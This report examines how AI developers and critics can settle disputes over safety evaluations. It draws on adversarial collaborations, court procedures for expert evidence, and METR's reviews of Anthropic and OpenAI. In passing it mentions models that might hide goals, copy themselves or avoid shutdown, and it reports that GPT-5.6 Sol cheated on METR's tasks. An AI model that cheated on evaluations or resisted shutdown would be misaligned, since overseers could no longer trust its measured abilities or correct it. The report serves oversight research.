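According to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the largest adversarial collaboration is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. In global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an important part. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and the theory's advocates look for the relevant network towards the back of the brain.

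Advocates of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neuroscientists committed to neither. Together they registered the design, the conflicting predictions and the interpretation of each outcome in advance. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. The consortium showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time while recording their brain activity with scanners or electrodes inside the skull. The workspace advocates predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The integrated information advocates predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image remained.

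*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported that both theories had failed on a central prediction. The second prefrontal burst was generally missing, and so was the lasting synchrony. Each theory also had some success, since activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image and the frontal cortex carried some information about what people saw.

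The consortium did not declare a winner. It drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could reasonably keep the core of a theory after a failed prediction and should judge the theory by how it develops over time. Advocates of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. They cannot easily blame poor equipment for the missing burst because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when an image appeared, and other parts of the brain responded clearly when it vanished.

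A more bitter quarrel followed the consortium's announcement of its first results in 2023, when more than 100 researchers outside the project signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The philosopher Tim Bayne, in PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, counts this as a low point in the debate. The signatories complained that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central ideas. The theory's own advocates had chosen those predictions, but that did not oblige anyone else to accept them. Other critics may likewise reject a safety test that a developer and one critic have agreed on.

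### A future AI evaluation as the point of difference

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

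The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts. Members of the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended them, so they may not represent AI experts in general. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

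| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics' arguments had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

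Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants for cruxes, questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views, and the concerned group said it would worry less if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

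An invented example shows why a question that matters to both sides may do little to bring them together. One forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the other at 1%, a gap of 24 points. Both think there is a 35% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous ability. If the evaluators find it, the forecasts will rise to 35% and 2%, a gap of 33 points. If they do not, the forecasts will fall to 19.6% and 0.5%, a gap of about 19 points. The average gap, weighted by probability, is still 24 points.

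This always happens when two people think a finding equally likely. It may bring them closer, but they cannot expect it to do so on average. They do better with a finding whose probability they dispute. Suppose the worried forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the evaluators will find the ability, and the sceptic thinks there is only a 10% chance. If the evaluators find it, the forecasts rise to 35% and 5.5%. If they do not, the forecasts fall to 10% and 0.5%. An observer who thinks there is a 35% chance that they will find it would expect the gap between the forecasts to shrink from 24 points to 16.5. The protocol's search for a result that the two sides predict differently has the same purpose.

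The wording of a crux also has to be precise. In *I find myself confused about the operationalizations of a few things*, a comment on the study, a reader asked how hard the evaluation question was meant to be. An AI system whose copies can restart one another has a much easier task than one that must break into secured computing clusters. Unless the two groups settle such details now, they could end up arguing in 2030 about whether the finding had occurred.

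The participants in this study forecast what evaluators would find but did not design or run an evaluation. The other three collaborations described here dealt with human psychology and the brain. They show how opponents behave when they design a test together, but they are only indirect evidence of how a developer and its critics would behave, because a developer has a product to sell and controls access to the model.

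### Can the losing side explain the result away?

Kahneman admitted that he had thought of his explanation for the second Linda experiment only after seeing the data. A written record of predictions cannot prevent this, but it shows readers which explanations came late. A late explanation can still be made testable. Kahneman predicted that the effect would return without any fillers if participants had to do something mildly distracting at the same time, which any laboratory could check.

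A release decision leaves less time for such checks. If the developer in the laboratory example finds a gap of 22 points, its scientists may offer an innocent explanation, perhaps that the people with the model happened to be more dexterous. They might be right. But the developer controls the release, so it has an incentive to keep producing late explanations if they can postpone the safeguards. The two sides could agree in advance that a late explanation may change the next trial but not the action that follows this one. The developer would add the safeguards, and it could remove them if the next trial supported its explanation.

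### Is the agreed test too narrow to matter?

Opponents often reach agreement by narrowing the question, and the answer may then leave most of their dispute unresolved. Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the AI risk study, and Gregory Mitchell argued in 2009 that adversarial collaboration is most feasible when people need it least. It works well for opponents who have testable theories, common standards and mutual respect, and poorly for those who disagree about method and have political allies who treat any concession as weakness. Disputes about AI safety share features with both cases. The parties can often test a claim about what a model can do, but critics who want a legal mandate may have little reason to compromise.

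A narrow test can still be enough for a narrow decision. A developer and a critic can decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards against novices in a laboratory, for example, without agreeing about human extinction. For wider disputes, researchers can choose their questions more systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to map linked forecasting questions about AI risk and measured how informative each question was.

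Some disputes have no decisive experiment. McQueen and Müller wrote their template for such disputes after several years of criticising each other's theories in philosophy and physics. The template has two roles, an advocate who defends a claim and a critic. They intend it for contested arguments and policy proposals as well as theories, so it could apply to a developer's argument that its model is safe. METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would have detected hidden goals would be a suitable case.

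Under the template, Anthropic and METR would first identify the weak points in Anthropic's argument and agree on what kind of reasoning would answer METR's concern. METR would write the strongest version of Anthropic's argument that it could, in its own words, and Anthropic would check it for accuracy. METR would then develop its objections, and Anthropic would confirm that they addressed the argument it was making. Anthropic would reply using only what it had already published. They would repeat the last two stages until METR conceded that a new and non-obvious argument had answered its objection, or Anthropic conceded that its case needed revision. A neutral mediator could help them with procedure.

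METR would not have to say that the model was safe, and Anthropic would not have to withdraw its whole report. McQueen and Müller chose these modest endings because people rarely abandon a position they have defended for years. But they consider an objection not worth publishing if the advocate answers it easily. That rule would be a mistake for a safety argument, because a regulator would want to know that a critic had raised the objection and accepted the answer. The evidence for the template is also thin, since it comes mainly from its inventors' own two projects.

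### Can a study finish before the model is out of date?

The Cogitate consortium published its plan in February 2023 and its first results more than two years later, in April 2025. McQueen and Müller noted in July 2026 that the consortium was still releasing results from its second experiment. AI developers may replace a model within months, and SecureBio had only four days to test Astra.

A study can be smaller than Cogitate's. Participants in the AI risk project finished in eight weeks, and the Linda experiments needed only short questionnaires. Mellers and colleagues recommend agreeing on deadlines at the start, because delay tends to make opponents quarrel. AI may also speed up some of the work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* to help psychologists who disagreed about how much members of minority groups stand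 out to observers.

Many disagreements about method can also be studied on an older model. A developer and a critic could use last year's model to find out how much a better harness raises the score, or whether success on a proxy task predicts success on a harder one. They could then write down a method and use it on each new model within the few days available. They would have to finish the study before agreeing on the method, but they would not need to repeat it before every release.

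New models can still behave in ways that the two sides did not anticipate. If they had based their scoring rule on a model that rarely cheated, they would have been unprepared for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating prevented METR from making a robust estimate. The two sides should therefore list in the agreement which changes would reopen it, such as cheating on more than 5% of attempts or a new way for the model to use tools. At the start, they could also give the arbiter the power to settle, within a day or two, any disagreement about whether a change is large enough.

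## What can joint expert sessions, mediation and adjudication add?

Adversarial collaboration depends on opponents who want to work together and can agree on an arbiter. Courts and public agencies often have to settle technical disputes between people who don't want to cooperate. They may question opposing experts together, hire a mediator to organise a joint study, ask a neutral panel to decide, or let a trusted outside body re-examine confidential data.

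These procedures come from outside AI, so this section applies them to the invented laboratory test as an illustration, not as an account of current practice. In that test, the developer found a 10-point gap between two groups of 30 novices and concluded from it that its model gave no meaningful help.

### Questioning opposing experts together

In a traditional trial, lawyers question each side's expert separately, and in Australia months could pass between the two. Australian judges therefore began to hear opposing experts at the same time. Lawyers call this concurrent expert evidence or, informally, hot-tubbing, and a guide on Mondaq describes it as the norm in civil trials in New South Wales. The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note* (2016) sets out the usual steps:

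1. The parties try to agree on the questions for the experts and the facts the experts should assume.
2. Each expert writes a report that states its assumptions and admits any gaps in the data. The party that hired the expert must supply all the relevant information, including anything that harms its case.
3. The experts meet without lawyers, sometimes with a neutral facilitator. They must ignore any instruction to avoid agreement.
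4. They write a joint report on what they agree, partly agree and disagree about, with reasons.
5. At the hearing they sit together while the judge takes them through the report issue by issue. They can question one another, and the lawyers can question all of them.

The Federal Court of Australia's sample instructions, *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences*, also forbid experts to show the lawyers drafts of the joint report, so an expert can concede a point in a draft without a lawyer trying to reverse it.

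Experts often disagree on fewer points than their separate reports suggest. Oxera's *Using the 'hot tub'*, an article by an Australian judge, describes experts who reached different conclusions because the parties paying them had given them different assumptions. Nobody had asked either expert what they would conclude from the other's assumptions.

An English competition case shows how much a joint session can settle. Streetmap, a British map website, sued Google for putting a clickable Google map at the top of its search results, which pushed links to Streetmap further down. Each company hired an economist, and much of the economists' written evidence consisted of different measurements of how people searched for maps. In *Streetmap.EU Limited v Google Inc*, the judge, Roth (2016), wrote that questioning them together had considerably shortened the economic evidence and produced a useful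 amount of agreement on the basic economics. But the economists remained very divided about how to interpret some of the data, and Roth thought each tended to argue for the company that had hired him.

The economists considered the example of a dominant supermarket that kept its best shelves for its own brands of tea and biscuits. Google's economist seemed to accept that this could be unfair competition if shelf position was important for attracting customers. A facilitator could similarly ask the developer's scientist whether the model would be giving meaningful help if it tripled novices' success at the step that the laboratory test left out. If the scientist says yes, the two sides disagree only about what would happen at that step, which a trial could test.

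English courts formally adopted concurrent evidence in 2013. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, later reviewed how well it was working. Its report, *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), drew on survey responses from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses.

| Share who thought that concurrent evidence | Judges | Lawyers | Expert witnesses |
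|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| Helped the court to decide disputed issues | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| Saved time at the hearing | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

These are the opinions of a small group, many of whom had chosen to use the procedure, and they do not show whether courts reached more accurate decisions. The procedure saves time at the hearing, but a judge who leads the questioning has to master the evidence beforehand.

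The expert witnesses had some complaints about fairness. About 39% said the judge had not asked them the same questions as the opposing expert, and 35% had learned only on the day that they would give evidence together. One said the session was almost a case of "who dominates wins". An AI company's scientist could easily dominate a critic who had seen the data only that week. The chair should therefore give the critic time to study the data, and should alternate which expert answers first.

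For the laboratory test, the developer would submit the protocol, every participant's score on each step, their conversations with the model, and a record of which version they used. The critic would submit written objections with supporting evidence. The developer's test designer and statistician would then meet a biologist and a statistician chosen by the critic. The facilitator would be someone who had run laboratory trials but had no stake in this one. Lawyers, sales staff and campaigners would stay away until the experts had signed a joint statement, which might look like this:

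| Question | Position | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test rule out a 15-point benefit? | Agreed that it does not | The confidence interval reaches 32 points |
| Should the developer also report the average number of steps completed? | Agreed that it should | A pass mark of eight could hide a large difference |
| Does the missing step matter? | Disputed | The developer's expert thinks success there depends on practice, and the critic's expert thinks good instructions are enough |
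| Was a plain chat window a fair setup? | Partly agreed | It was fair for a beginner working alone but not for one with a skilled helper, and the experts disagree about which attacker to plan for |

Once its own statistician had signed the first line, the developer would find it hard to keep claiming that the model gave no meaningful help. The biologists cannot settle the dispute about the chat window, because it depends on who is likely to attempt an attack. A government security specialist might know more about that.

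In court, an expert's duty to the judge overrides any duty to the party that pays. A developer's employee isn't protected by a duty like this, so the company would have to promise in writing not to punish its scientists for what they concede. The Civil Justice Council considers joint questioning unsuitable when one side seriously doubts an expert's honesty or competence. A critic who suspects the developer of hiding results needs access to its records more than a discussion with its scientists.

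### Planning a study with a mediator

Joint fact-finding starts before the parties have a result to argue about. John Ehrmann and Barbara Stinson described the method in a 1999 handbook on consensus building, and *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) recommended it for bringing science into public policy.

The Water Diplomacy blog divides the process into six steps. The agency that has to make the decision usually convenes it. The agency first checks that there is a technical question to answer, then brings the interested parties together. The parties define the scope of the study, have it carried out, evaluate the results and communicate them. They may commission experts whom they all trust. According to *Types of ECR Processes*, a US government guide to environmental conflict resolution, they can also each choose an expert, so that the group includes people who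 interpret the science differently.

A mediator can help the parties through these steps. The CAO, which handles complaints about projects financed by the World Bank Group's private-sector arms, says its mediators first help the parties agree on ground rules for confidentiality, disclosure and dealing with the media. Together they decide which issues the parties are willing to mediate. The mediator then finds out what each party needs and explores possible settlements, for example through independent fact-finding and joint site visits. A facilitator usually has a smaller role and may only keep the discussion on track.

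A blog post by MM in *Joint Fact Finding* cites the Bats and Wind Energy Cooperative as an example. Conservationists, the wind industry and US government agencies founded the cooperative in 2003 to study why wind turbines were killing bats and how to prevent it. At a Pennsylvania wind farm, Edward Arnett of Bat Conservation International and his colleagues tested keeping some turbines from turning in light winds. In 2011 they reported that this reduced bat deaths by between 44% and 93%, while lowering the site's annual output by no more than about 1%. A cheap remedy suited everyone involved, an advantage that AI developers and their critics may not have. If the only remedy had been to close the wind farm, the industry would have had less reason to help look for it.

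For the laboratory test, a government institute such as UK AISI could convene the talks. The developer and the critic would attend, along with a biosecurity official and someone who trains laboratory beginners. The mediator would speak to each privately, then help them write terms of reference, which all would sign before the first novice arrived. The terms might require 140 people in each group, a harmless procedure chosen by two biologists whom both sides accept, and an outside statistician who sends the results to everyone on the same day. They should also state who pays. Drug companies sometimes make a comparable agreement with their regulator about a trial's design.

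Joint fact-finding can include people whom an adversarial collaboration usually leaves out, such as those who will act on the answer or live with the consequences. MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* acknowledges that participants may still disagree at the end, because they have different values and may interpret the same data differently. A developer and a critic could both accept that the model raises novices' success rate by eight points but disagree about whether the public should have to bear that risk.

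### Asking a neutral panel to decide

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, to judge the disputed facts behind public decisions. He wanted to separate scientific questions from political ones and to stop scientists from acting as both advocates and judges.

In 1976 a US government task force designed a trial version of a science court. A case manager for each side would list that side's factual claims. Any claim the other side accepted would go straight into the findings. The case managers would argue about the rest and cross-examine each other in front of a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would publish its judgment on the facts but make no policy recommendations. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota tried to arrange a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the court never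 sat.

Critics of the idea objected that facts and values are hard to separate, and the 15-point threshold in the laboratory test supports their objection. A panel of biologists could estimate how often a given increase in novices' success would lead to a real attack, but it could not determine scientifically how much additional risk is acceptable. Someone with public authority would have to decide that, or the parties would have to agree on it before the panel met.

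Businesses use a narrower form of adjudication called expert determination. They agree in their contract that an expert will decide a technical question if they cannot, and they either name the expert or set out how to appoint one. In the English case Jones v Sherwood Computer Services, the price of a company depended on its sales, and the two sides' accountants disagreed about which transactions counted. Under the contract, the question went to an independent accounting firm. One side challenged the firm's answer, but the Court of Appeal refused to reopen it because the firm had done what the contract required.

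METR had a similar counting problem when deciding how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. A developer and an evaluator could agree in their contract that an outside software engineer would classify any disputed attempt within two days. An expert can answer such a narrow question quickly, but the parties have to word it carefully in the contract, because a court may hold them to an answer that one of them thinks is wrong.

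In the laboratory dispute, each side would send the panel the same data and its own short written case, and the panel would return a decision with reasons. The panel should start with the question most likely to make the others unnecessary. In the Streetmap case, Google denied that it dominated the search market. Under a consent order, the court assumed that it did and first considered whether Google's conduct had been abusive. If the conduct had not been abusive, nobody would need to spend time and money arguing about dominance.

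The panel could likewise assume, for the sake of argument, that the developer had chosen a fair proxy task, model version and setup. Even then, 60 participants were too few to rule out a 15-point benefit. The panel could therefore reject the developer's conclusion without deciding whether the missing step mattered. The developer would still need a better test, and the agreement should state whether the developer could release the model in the meantime. The decision would bind only the parties to the agreement, so other critics could keep objecting.

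### Re-examining confidential data

A panel can decide fairly only if it has reliable data, and a critic may not trust data that the developer refuses to release. Air-pollution researchers in the United States faced this problem in 1997. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults had found a difference of 17%. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both studies to support new limits on fine particles, some people in Congress and industry demanded to see the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

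Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute typically receives half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines, so neither the regulator nor the industry could easily dismiss it as the other's ally. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how it did the work.

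The institute first appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but it did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about the proposed limits. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of research. A workshop of 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, discussed which questions to examine. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis, and the panel chose a team from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

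In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement about the data. The analysts would have full access through a secure computing facility and would return or dispose of their copies afterwards. The original researchers would keep ownership of the data, answer technical questions and publish their comments alongside the results, but take no part in the new analysis. The institute presented the analysis plan for public comment and appointed a separate panel to review the findings.

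Krewski's team began by checking a sample of the original records and repeating the published calculations. It found a few errors, none of which were material. Its estimates were 28% for Six Cities, compared with the original 26%, and 18% for the Cancer Society study, compared with 17%.

The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out. Most of these changes made little difference. But when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study, the association between fine particles and deaths became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant. Including sulphur dioxide also weakened the association in the Cancer Society data. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the additional deaths. The reanalysis thus confirmed that the original researchers' data and calculations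 were sound, but it also gave critics evidence that the effect of fine particles was less certain than the headline figures suggested.

The reanalysis did not end the political argument. Critics in Congress and the EPA itself attacked the study as "secret science" (Harvard Magazine, 2018). In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule to restrict its use of studies whose data were not public. People who oppose a costly regulation can keep demanding that the data be made public even after a body funded partly by industry has checked the data.

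A similar institute could re-examine the laboratory test. The developer would give the institute's analysts the participants' records, video of the bench work, the conversations with the model and the tested version of the model. The analysts would count the successes again and check whether the conclusion changed if the pass mark were seven steps, or if they left out people who had barely used the model. They would publish a report with comments from both sides, but keep personal details and hazardous instructions in the secure facility.

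But no reanalysis could supply the missing step or recruit more novices. Krewski's team faced a similar limit. Six cities provided too little data for most of the additional analyses, so the team ran most of those on the Cancer Society's 154 cities. AI analysts could combine trials from several developers if the developers had kept compatible records. To check whether a model would have done better with a different setup, they would also need its developer to keep the exact model and harness it had tested.

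The air-pollution project took more than three years from Harvard's request to the final report. An AI institute would have to be much faster to influence a model's release. The Health Effects Institute needed almost a year to select its analysts and sign the data agreement, so an AI institute could save time by doing both before any dispute arose.

### Who would take part?

AI developers and government testers have used parts of these procedures. The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests resembled a joint expert session, but it had no neutral chair and OpenAI made the final decisions. The international network's list of agreed practices and open questions resembles a joint statement, but it was written by colleagues rather than opponents.

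A formal version needs a neutral person who understands the subject. Someone who has run clinical trials or taught laboratory beginners could judge much of the laboratory test without knowing how to build an AI model. It is harder to find a neutral person for a dispute about whether a model hides its goals, because many of the people who understand such tests work for a developer or depend on one for access. The Health Effects Institute's approach would help here. The institute considered how close and recent a candidate's connections with the original researchers were, and it accepted some people with known opinions.

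Both sides also need access to the same evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose documents, but an outside critic of an AI test usually has no right to demand them. The air-pollution project offers a compromise in which critics help choose the questions and a trusted team examines the data for them, but this will satisfy only critics who had a say in choosing the team.

The hardest condition to meet is that the parties must have a reason to attend. English judges can order experts to give evidence together even if one party objects. Harvard was under no such order, but its study was under attack in Congress and it could not release the data without breaking its promise to the participants. The developer in the laboratory example can release its model without meeting anyone. It might agree to a joint session if a regulator or a large customer refused to rely on a disputed test. It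 could also commit to one by contract before it knew the test result, when it might still win any later dispute.

Critics also need a reason to take part. If they accept a binding decision, they may have to stop criticising a test they still think is inadequate. They give up less by signing a joint statement, because it records their remaining objections and they can still repeat them in public.

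## How do a developer and an outside reviewer work through their disagreements?

Some AI developers have agreed to itemised review, in which an outside reviewer goes through the developer's safety argument claim by claim, lists each disagreement and grades how much it matters. The developer can answer, correct its argument or let the disagreement stand. No judge or neutral panel decides who is right, and AI developers rarely have to answer to one.

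In spring 2026, METR and Anthropic used itemised review in a dispute about whether one of Anthropic's models could take over the work of AI researchers.

### A safety claim that rested on 16 people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. One was automated research and development (R&D), in which a model does the work of human researchers and greatly speeds up a field such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic feared this could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the model also had dangerous goals, it might cause a catastrophe without anyone directing it.

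Anthropic judged this risk very low because it thought its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from being able to fully automate such work. To support this, it compared the model with an entry-level researcher at the company, since a model that could not replace one could hardly replace whole research teams.

Anthropic could no longer take much reassurance from its automated tests. Opus 4.6 had scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613.

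Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the harness). The threshold was a probability above 50%, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. But their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity.

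### What METR objected to

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) questioned almost every part of Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result, though few people would call 40% very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

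The survey's title included ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's system of safety levels, and Anthropic told staff in the opening that their answers would be a main input to ruling that tier in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR accepted that Anthropic could reasonably tell staff what the survey was for, but thought this wording might nudge them to understate the model's abilities.

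Five of the 16 employees surveyed did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that these employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

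Even friendly follow-ups can distort a result if they go only to people whose answers imply more risk. Some of the 11 who chose the lowest answer may also have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic would not have found out. The company could have avoided this by asking everyone to explain their answer.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the model accurately. Its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of such surveys, especially when respondents have to estimate what a model might do with better tools. People who judge badly can err in either direction, so this objection is a reason to trust the survey less, but it doesn't show that the model was more capable than staff thought. METR wanted more than 16 responses, though even a thousand answers of "under 50%" wouldn't show where between zero and 50% the probability lies.

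Two further objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. First, AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. METR described a company whose models write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose the overall direction. Anthropic's own report supports this objection, because its recommendations for the industry defined the dangerous ability as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams, but its main argument dealt only with full automation.

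Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, for example, dangerous biology. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but said that Anthropic should argue for it and, ideally, support it with evidence from those fields.

### Seven weeks of correspondence

On 6 March 2026 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential supplement. It contained the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of AI research. The two organisations discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

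During the correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the main question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR objected that Anthropic therefore could not claim that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one gave no direct answer. METR also noticed that Anthropic had asked staff to assume only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding but left that word out of its report.

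On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. In the original, METR assessed the report as it stood that day. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct both errors. METR had used this format in March for its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR recommended that people read the original. Without the original, a developer could fix an error before the review came out, and the public might never learn that the error had existed.

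In its reviews, METR said it expected Anthropic to make the corrections, but it did not confirm that Anthropic had made them. METR promised another review if anything in the revised report materially changed its opinions. It did not promise a similar follow-up on its advice about future surveys, and the reviews mention no commitment by Anthropic to follow that advice. Anthropic surveyed its staff again when it assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

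Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. It could also ask METR to remove confidential material, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic used neither power. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none appeared. This was a useful protection, but a reviewer may still soften a criticism to avoid a veto. METR said it wanted future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block a whole review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate exercise with four companies, for which METR had already secured agreements that gave the companies no right to approve the public report.

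### What the grades mean

METR graded each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the conclusion. METR found four minor issues, five significant ones and no critical ones.

| METR's objection | Grade | Updated review |
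|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
| The lowest available answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Kept |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Kept |
| AI could greatly speed up research without full automation | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early indicator | Significant | Kept |
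| Anthropic left out the word "modest" | Minor | Removed |
| Follow-ups may have biased the answers | Minor | Kept |
| The title and wording may have biased the answers | Minor | Kept |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Kept |

The two objections that METR removed were about how Anthropic had described the survey, and Anthropic could address them by changing a few words. It would have needed a new survey or a stronger argument to answer most of the others.

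METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Its own tests of the model helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data that METR found helpful.

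METR was right to use everything it knew, but because it graded no issues as critical, readers may wrongly conclude that Anthropic's argument was basically sound. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough.

Similarly, in the invented laboratory test of 60 novices, a critic who had seen several larger trials with the same result might grade the small sample as a significant issue, while one who had seen no other trials might grade it as critical. A reviewer could prevent this confusion by giving each objection two grades, one based only on the developer's evidence and one based on everything the reviewer knows.

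The outside evidence also came too late to help with the original release, because a model can't have months of safe public use before it comes out. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had developed Mythos Preview, which neither Anthropic's February argument nor METR's review covered. A lack of public reports is better evidence against full automation than against faster research inside AI companies, which outsiders would find hard to see.

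### OpenAI asks for advice on gpt-oss

The year before, METR had been one of the outside assessors of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had retrained to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked the assessors for advice on its method instead of independent tests, explaining that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat such work.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned better elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

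Several of them concerned ProtocolQA, a test that includes finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's score on it could therefore be especially important when OpenAI decided whether the model had reached the "High" threshold in its safety framework. At METR's urging, OpenAI made further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' abilities, and all the models were run again on a corrected version. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors, to prepare it better for the test.

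METR judged that OpenAI had fully implemented five of the six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High threshold and the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it decides by weighing test results together with likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

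Holistic judgment has some merit, since a single score can mislead. But while METR could examine how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, it did not know what result would have been too dangerous. OpenAI's internal advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, and outsiders could not tell how close it had come. METR suggested that a developer could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

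OpenAI adopted fewer of the less urgent recommendations. It counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while the figures in METR's own table add up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

The recommendation about safeguards fell outside the review's final scope, although OpenAI had invited such suggestions in an earlier version of its guidelines. METR had given the recommendation low priority.

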